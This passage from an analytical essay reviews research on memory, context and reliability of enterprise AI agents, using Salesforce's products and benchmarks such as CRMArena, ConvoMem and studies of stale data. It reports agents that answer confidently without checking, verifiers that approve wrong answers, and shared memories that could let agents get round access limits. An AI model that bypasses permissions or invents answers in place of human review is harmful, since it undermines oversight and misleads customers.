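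| Supermemory | 59.2% | 20.0% | Not reported |

All three researchers work for Mem0, which came first in two of the three columns. For a buyer, the more useful result is that performance depends heavily on the rest of the agent. Replacing GPT-5.6-Luna with MiniMax M3 lowered Mem0's score by 23 percentage points, while adding Mem0 to GPT-5.6-Luna raised the score by only five.

With GPT-5.6-Luna, Mem0 was more accurate and faster than the program's own memory but raised the total cost from $61 to $96, which fits the trilemma. Supermemory was less accurate, slower and more than five times as expensive. A company that buys a memory product may do worse on all three, so it should test the product with the agent it uses.

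DolphinBench doesn't show whether reading the full history still works best, because none of its agents did so. Rathi and colleagues accept that rereading everything can produce high scores, but object to the cost and delay. Each worker's messages came to about 500,000 tokens, so a model with a million-token context window might have been able to read them all. Until someone tests an agent that does, the ConvoMem ranking is evidence only about models from 2025 and one version of Mem0.

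### What Salesforce's software stores

Salesforce's engineers chose stored facts for their product. *How Agentic Memory Enables Durable, Reliable AI Agents* (Bhonsle, Abraham and Govindarajan) describes a pipeline that adds, updates, deletes or ignores each possible memory. A "write gate" admits only those of high enough quality. Each record includes its type, time, source and a confidence score. The software attaches the record to the customer's profile, so it is available whether Keller next uses the website or the phone.

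Before saving a record, the software uses embeddings to look for similar ones, then checks their meaning. The second check matters because "Keller is moving to Denver" and "Keller is moving from Denver" would have similar embeddings. When Keller writes again, a "read gate" passes on only the memories relevant to the task. A request for a replacement should bring up her address but not her taste in coffee. Small models do the routine extraction and checking to keep costs down.

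Bhonsle and colleagues argue that putting raw history in the context window adds delay, cost and distracting noise. ConvoMem supports them on delay and cost, but found that for short histories the noise did less harm than the facts Mem0 missed. Their better argument is that separate records are easier to control, because an employee can inspect a single record, correct it or restrict who sees it. This is much harder when the agent works from raw chat history. Bhonsle and colleagues say they replay past interactions to test whether memories are correct, current and safe, but they publish no results.

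Memory also may not start at zero, because their product can draw memories from chats with human staff, older chatbots, spreadsheets and PDF files. A customer of ten years could have a large history on the agent's first day, and some form of extraction or retrieval would then make sense from the beginning.

### False and outdated memories

An agent with no address for Keller will probably ask for one, but an agent with the wrong address may ship the grinder there. Bhonsle and colleagues give trusted company records priority over casual remarks in conversation. This rule would protect the shop if Keller claimed that a representative had promised her a full refund and the billing system showed otherwise. But in the Denver example the company's record is outdated, so an agent following the rule would ship the grinder to Chicago.

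A better rule would choose the source based on the kind of fact. Keller is the best source for where she lives, and the billing system is the best source for what the shop has paid her. The engineers also want memories to reflect uncertainty when sources disagree. In this case, a low confidence score could prompt the agent to ask which address is right.

Dates cause a subtler problem. Pakhomov and colleagues found that agents usually failed on changing facts because they couldn't tell which update was the latest. Recording the time of each remark should help, but Keller mentioned her move in February and didn't move until the end of March. A parcel sent in early March should still go to Chicago, so the record needs both the date she mentioned the new address and the date it takes effect. Mem0's standard version might delete the Chicago address a month too soon. A second version, which stores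 facts as a network of people, places and relationships, keeps old facts but marks them as invalid.

The wording of a memory also matters. "Keller says a representative promised her a full refund" is true even if nobody made the promise. If the extraction model shortens it to "A representative promised Keller a full refund", another agent may pay her. In announcing its Enterprise AI Harness, a planned set of shared tools for agents, Salesforce describes a "compounding intelligence loop" in which each interaction adds memories for later ones. Mistakes could compound in the same way. If an agent repeats the false promise in a reply, the software can extract it again from that new conversation, and the promise will then appear to have two sources.

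### Who may read a memory

Agent Memory, which Salesforce announced on 3 December 2026, shares what one agent learns with other agents. In an example from Dotson, a customer tells a sales agent that their company plans to expand into Europe, and a marketing agent could use this when planning campaigns. But the customer may have meant it only for the sales team, and an unannounced expansion could be commercially sensitive.

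A shared memory could let agents bypass the limits that a company sets with Agent Identity. Motamedi told Dotson that she gives some of her agents the same permissions she has. If one of them saved a fact from a restricted contract, another agent with no access to the contract could read that fact unless the memory kept the contract's restrictions. Salesforce's source tracking would make it possible to keep them. The read gate that Bhonsle and colleagues describe could not replace those restrictions, because it checks whether a memory is relevant to the task, and a confidential fact may be highly relevant.

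Salesforce says the harness will let agents see only the customer information they are authorised to see. It plans to begin releasing the new features early in its 2028 fiscal year, which starts in February 2027.

Bhonsle and colleagues also warn that an agent can mistakenly keep private details from a single session. Keller might explain a late return by saying she was in hospital. The agent needs that detail for one decision, and the marketing agent never needs it. If she later asks the shop to erase it, staff have to delete the chat, the memory drawn from the chat and any summary that mentions her hospital stay. An agent that rereads the full history keeps no such copies, so deleting the chat would usually be enough.

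## Does better context make agents reliable?

An agent can have the right delivery date and refund policy and still refund the wrong amount. Salesforce's researchers have measured how often agents fail at this kind of work in simulated companies whose records are already in one system. Scattered data can't explain these failures, so the failure rates roughly indicate how much unreliability would remain after a company combined its records.

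### Salesforce's tests on tidy data

CRMArena, the first of these tests, has nine tasks in customer relationship management (CRM), the kind of software Salesforce sells. Savarese wrote for Salesforce in 2025 that agents succeeded at function calling in this test less than 65% of the time, even with guided prompting. Salesforce's *CRMArena Leaderboard* lists a matching result, 64.3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model's scores on the nine tasks ranged from 24.6% to 99.2%, which illustrates jagged intelligence better than the average does.

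Savarese also co-wrote the follow-up, *CRMArena-Pro* (Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2025), which tested agents on 19 kinds of task in sales, service and price quoting. The researchers generated records for two invented companies, removed the duplicates, checked the formats and loaded everything into Salesforce's software. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 58% of tasks at one company and 54% at the other when each request contained all the details. When a simulated user revealed the details a few at a time, no model completed more than 35% of tasks.

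These are almost certainly the figures Savarese cites for "simple" and "complex" tasks. Those labels are misleading, because both conditions used the same kinds of task, but in the "complex" one the agent had to ask for the information it needed. Huang and colleagues read 20 of Gemini's failures and found that in nine the agent hadn't gathered all the necessary information, which a data platform can't supply if only the customer has it.

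Success also varied by skill. Gemini completed 83–90% of tasks that involved following a set workflow, but about 35% of those that involved finding and reasoning about text. At the company where it had completed 54% of tasks, it refused 0.4% of requests for confidential information. Explicit instructions raised the refusal rate to 24%, but its success on ordinary customer questions fell from 39% to 33%. A company would do better to block the agent's access to restricted records than to rely on it to refuse requests for them.

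The newest results are higher. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) tested 16 systems at Salesforce on 555 tasks. Success rates ranged from 64.3% to 83.6%, with Gemini 3.8 Flash first. Comparing the two tests can't measure progress because their tasks are different. Customer support was by far the hardest area, with an average success rate of 56%.

These agents had to change records as well as answer questions, and the researchers checked the records afterwards. Grading only the replies would have overstated the success of four leading systems by about 11 percentage points. In one case, an agent told the customer the right thing but processed a $15.50 checkout twice, which doubled the customer's loyalty points and introduced an error into data that had been correct.

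Banerjee and colleagues also ran the whole test three times, which helps show whether an agent fails on the same tasks each time, a question Savarese's matrix leaves open. Gemini 3.8 Flash averaged 85.5% and passed 78% of the tasks in all three runs. If its failures had been random, it would have passed only about 63% of the tasks every time (0.855³). Most of its failures were therefore on the same tasks, which a company could learn to give to people. Still, Gemini passed 480 tasks in each of the second and third runs, but 30 tasks had different outcomes between the two.

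### Finding information and using it

Company knowledge is rarely as orderly as a CRM database. In *Benchmarking Deep Search over Heterogeneous Enterprise Data*, Choubey, Peng and colleagues (2025) simulated a software company with 530 employees, 30 products and 39,190 items, including chat messages, meeting transcripts, documents and code changes. A typical question asks who reviewed a product's requirements document. Some of the reviewers commented in a chat and others in a meeting.

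The Salesforce researchers tested the same models with different amounts of help, which separates failures to find information from failures to use it. The table gives average scores out of 100 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| What the model had | Score |
|---|---|
| Search tools for the whole company | 25.4 |
| Search tools for the right product's records | 41.9 |
| All the right product's records, without searching | 76.6 |
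| Only the records that contain the answer | 85.8 |

Search was the larger problem. Giving Gemini the right records added 60 points, while its failure to use them accounts for the last 14. The second row is good evidence for Savarese's view, because labelling records by product is basic metadata, and using those labels to narrow the search added 16 points without any change to the model. Letting Gemini read all of a product's records instead of searching them added another 35. But Llama 3.1 405B did worse this way, scoring 18.2 when it read all of one product's records and 35.3 when it searched them.

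Choubey and colleagues examined 50 questions on which Gemini scored zero despite having exactly the right records. It reasoned badly on 32, overlooked part of the evidence on 16 and didn't answer the other two. One common mistake was to credit people with work on an earlier release because they had discussed it.

Search has improved since then. In *AgenticRAG*, Suresh, Mak and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) let a model search repeatedly, open documents and look for passages inside them. It answered 92% of the financial questions in FinanceBench correctly, within two points of its score when given the true evidence. They didn't test it on Salesforce's mixture of chats and meetings, so the gap there may still be wide. Questions that span several databases also remain difficult. In *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?*, Ma, Shankar and colleagues (2026) tested agents on such questions,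 modelling the test on the scattered, duplicated and inconsistent data of real companies. The best agent got 57% right.

### Does it help to describe the data?

The most direct test of context comes from Oracle and two American universities. Sourati, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Context, Different Agents*, gave seven models 1,514 tasks from five benchmarks. The tasks required evidence from files, databases, documents and the web. The researchers switched three techniques on and off in all eight combinations:

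- **A semantic layer** describes each data source, what its columns mean, which units it uses and how it connects to other sources. The software puts the most relevant entries in the model's context at the start and tells the agent to verify them.
- **Orchestration** splits the work between a planner, several specialist agents and a verifier that checks their results.
- **Compaction** replaces the agent's growing history with a short working memory, which a model rewrites after every step.

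Without any of these, the models fell into three groups. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra nearly always inspected the data before answering. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 often answered without inspecting it. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4.7-Flash inspected it, but sometimes gave up and answered that no relevant data existed. The table shows how each technique changed accuracy, in percentage points, and the cost of a task.

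| Technique | Models that investigate | Models that answer without looking | Models that give up early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic layer | −0.4 (1.9× cost) | +3.0 (1.4×) | +4.6 (1.1×) |
| Orchestration | −5.0 (1.7×) | +22.8 (4.0×) | +1.8 (2.3×) |
| Compaction | −2.0 (1.2×) | +0.3 (1.4×) | −1.2 (1.8×) |

The semantic layer is the closest of the three to what Savarese recommends, but on average it made no difference to the strongest models' performance. It did help agents find information. They started with the file at the top of the layer's list in 27–42% of runs, compared with 4–13% when they didn't have the layer. Models that tended to give up early did so less often with the layer, probably because they could see from it that the answer existed and where to look.

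With the layer, some strong agents stopped checking. Opus 5.5 stopped using tools in 73 runs where it had used them without the layer, and started using them in only 11. Across the strongest group of agents, accuracy fell from 68% to 31% on the runs where the agent stopped looking. Sourati and colleagues examined 100 answers from this group that had gone from right to wrong, and found that the layer had misled the agent in only two, while the agent had stopped checking in 25. They give the example of a layer that correctly describes a sales table as listing a price for each product. An agent that trusts the description reads that column and answers, while an agent that opens the table may notice a second column with discounted prices.

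Among agents that did look, the most common error was choosing the wrong part of the data, which caused about 40% of their wrong answers. Misreading documents or web pages caused 26%, and faulty computation only 9%. None of the three techniques removed the two main causes. An agent can learn from a definition what each column contains, but it still has to work out which column it needs to answer the question.

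GPT-5.4 doesn't reason step by step by default. Turning reasoning on raised its accuracy on KramaBench, one of the five benchmarks, from 37% to 72%, while the best combination of context techniques reached only 63%. More reasoning made little difference to GPT-5.5. A customer could still lose a great deal by choosing the wrong model, even though Savarese says Salesforce is moving away from its obsession with models.

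A good semantic layer may also be cheap to produce. On another benchmark, a layer written by a very small model improved GPT-5.4's accuracy by 12.7 points, compared with 14.7 for one written by GPT-5.5. This weakens the case for buying an expensive catalogue, at least when the necessary facts are visible in the data.

The study has limits that matter for Savarese's argument. GPT-5.5 wrote the layers for the main tests from the data alone, so they couldn't include what only employees know, such as which of three dates the refund policy refers to. Layers written by a company's staff might help more. The researchers also didn't vary the quality of the data, and they tested agents on giving answers rather than taking actions. Oracle, like Salesforce, sells data systems, so the disappointing result for the best models is more credible because it goes against Oracle's commercial interest.

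Earlier research was more favourable. Sourati and colleagues cite several studies in which describing a company's data to a model made its answers from databases more accurate. One of these, by Sequeda, Allemang and Jacob in 2024, studied knowledge graphs, which describe data as a network of things and relationships. Sourati and colleagues also cite two studies in which a fixed description, or a preselected part of one, could make capable models less accurate. The benefit of explaining data to a model seems to shrink as models get better at exploring it themselves.

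### What happens when the records are wrong

Savarese's claim is about data quality, so experiments that deliberately damage the data are a better test, and two have done this with tables. Heydari (2025), in *RADAR*, reports that leading models did markedly worse when tables contained missing values, outliers or contradictions. *How well do LLMs reason over tabular data, really?* (2025) found that duplicate entries reduced accuracy on most tasks, and that models mentioned duplicates less often than missing values. Missing values had mixed effects, and one model became better at looking things up.

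In a later experiment on agents, *AgentCheck*, Mazumder and Lia (2026) recorded what an agent's tools returned, changed one response and ran the agent again. Five agents coped with 92% of obvious faults, such as timeouts and error messages, but only 48% of cases in which a tool returned stale, contradictory, irrelevant or empty data. For the weakest agent, retrying fixed most of the timeouts but did little for stale data, because the tool returned the same data again. Mazumder and Lia wrote the data faults themselves, with only ten cases of each kind, and treat the result as a hypothesis.

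In *SARC-DQ*, Besanson (2026) had agents decide how much stock to order at a given unit price, then compared the cost of their decisions with what they would have spent had they seen the true price. When the records contained faults such as an out-of-date price, the agents made a costly ordering mistake in about 60% of cases. The rate was 60% for the cheapest of four Claude models and 62% for the most expensive, and none of the four ever raised a concern about the data.

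The agents had no way of knowing, because Besanson didn't show them the dates. The experiment therefore shows what happens when metadata doesn't reach the agent, but doesn't test how well a model would use it. One of Mazumder and Lia's cases partly tests this. They asked five agents for India's current population and gave them a figure from the 2011 census, clearly marked with its year. Three of the five presented it as current.

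Besanson's pilot also produced an odd result that supports Savarese's sense of urgency. Errors in the data do more damage as agents get better at following it. With vague instructions, Claude Sonnet 5 lost nothing from stale prices because it barely considered the price. With a clear ordering policy, it used the price properly, and stale prices led it to make costly mistakes in 42% of cases.

The rest of an agent's software matters too. For *DuMateBench*, Niu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 200 tasks from real sessions on an agent platform with millions of users, then added problems such as missing tools, network failures and distracting files. They ran five agent programs with four models each and found that an agent's ability to cope with these problems depended on the program as well as the model.

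Saved memories cause similar problems. *STAGE-Claw* (2026) reports that in a small test with four tasks and one model, scores fell after researchers added irrelevant memories, and fell more after they added false or conflicting ones.

Together, these experiments are the best support for Savarese's central claim, and nearly all the evidence comes from outside Salesforce. They show that bad records make agents less reliable, and Besanson's results suggest that a better model won't help if the warning signs never reach it. But the researchers knew which faults they had added. None of them cleaned up a real company's data and measured its agents before and after, which is the comparison a customer would most want to see.

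### Testing agents and knowing when to ask

Savarese calls for testing as well as context. In the same article for Salesforce, he says companies must test agents in simulated business environments before using them, much as an airline wouldn't launch an aircraft without stress-testing it. "Trial-and-error is not a strategy," he writes. The results above support him, since the same semantic layer helped some models and led to careless errors in others. A company can't tell from an average on someone else's benchmark which effect it will get.

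Salesforce's public tests don't fully meet his standard. In its post introducing CRMArena-Pro to businesses, Salesforce says such environments capture "the full complexity of enterprise operations" and recommends adding real-world "noise". But the researchers removed duplicates, and they didn't compare agents on clean and messy versions of the same records. A company could learn more from a private test on a copy of its own data, with the duplicates and old policies left in.

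Savarese's other safeguard, he told Computer Weekly, is for agents to have "some way" to assess their own confidence and let a human check the doubtful decisions, because an overconfident agent may invent an answer and bypass people. He doesn't say how agents would assess their confidence.

Current evidence suggests that agents have difficulty recognising when they lack the information to answer. Choubey and colleagues included 699 questions with no answer in their simulated company's records. The searching agents recognised between 6% and 64% of these as unanswerable, depending on the model. Asking a second model to check the answers doesn't solve the problem. In Sourati and colleagues' study, the verifier approved 87% of the wrong answers from the strongest group, and two of the three models in that group expressed uncertainty less often when they worked with a verifier. Besanson's agents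 would also have passed a confidence check, because a stale price looks normal.

Sending cases to people works better when the software has something definite to compare. Salesforce says one unnamed customer used its Account Matching tool, which matches identities with language models, to unify more than a million accounts in a month. The customer had a "95% match success rate" and sent the most complex 5% to employees. Salesforce doesn't say how many of the automatic matches were correct. If 1% were wrong, agents would be working from about 10,000 bad records with no sign that they were wrong.

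### Fixed steps

Rules can provide some of the consistency that models lack. Banerjee and colleagues built their test agent around a fixed routing graph. Each part of the graph handles one kind of job and gives the model only the instructions and tools for that job. The agent can't issue a refund by mistake while looking up an order, because the refund tool isn't available. They adapted some of the tasks from Salesforce's public collection of Agent Script recipes.

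Salesforce's customers also use fixed sequences. In an interview published by Salesforce, engineering director Sundar Vedula describes how Hero FinCorp, an Indian lender, processes loans for two-wheelers. An agent reads the application and checks it for problems, runs legal and credit checks through other systems, and then triggers a final series of automated steps. Vedula says this takes 30 minutes, compared with two days for the manual process, and produces 37% fewer form errors. He doesn't say how much of the improvement came from the model and how much from automating the sequence.

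Using fixed steps implies that better context won't make a model dependable enough to make every decision itself. The benchmark's 83.6% success rate is for Gemini and the routing graph together. Banerjee and colleagues didn't test the models without the graph, so the benchmark doesn't show how well they perform on their own. On tasks with explicit prohibitions, the systems avoided every forbidden action or change in 91% of attempts but completed the whole task correctly in only 67%. The researchers point out that an agent may avoid a forbidden action simply because the router never offered it the tool.

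Sourati and colleagues tested a very simple rule in which their software rejected any answer that GPT-5.5 gave before it had used a tool. On KramaBench, this raised the model's accuracy from 22% to 40%, but the full team of planner, specialists and verifier reached 73%. When forced to use a tool, GPT-5.5 typically ran one action, and in at least half of the runs it then repeated the answer it had already given.

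Rules also need good metadata, so Savarese's data work is useful even for models that gain nothing from reading definitions. Besanson put a check between the agent and the order. The check read each record's date and format, and replaced faulty values with approved ones. It caught every stale price, which a model reading only the contents of the records never did. But it missed every price that had silently changed units, because it had no rule for unit changes. Code can similarly hold back Maria Keller's refund if her delivery date is only an estimate, provided someone has recorded where the date came from.
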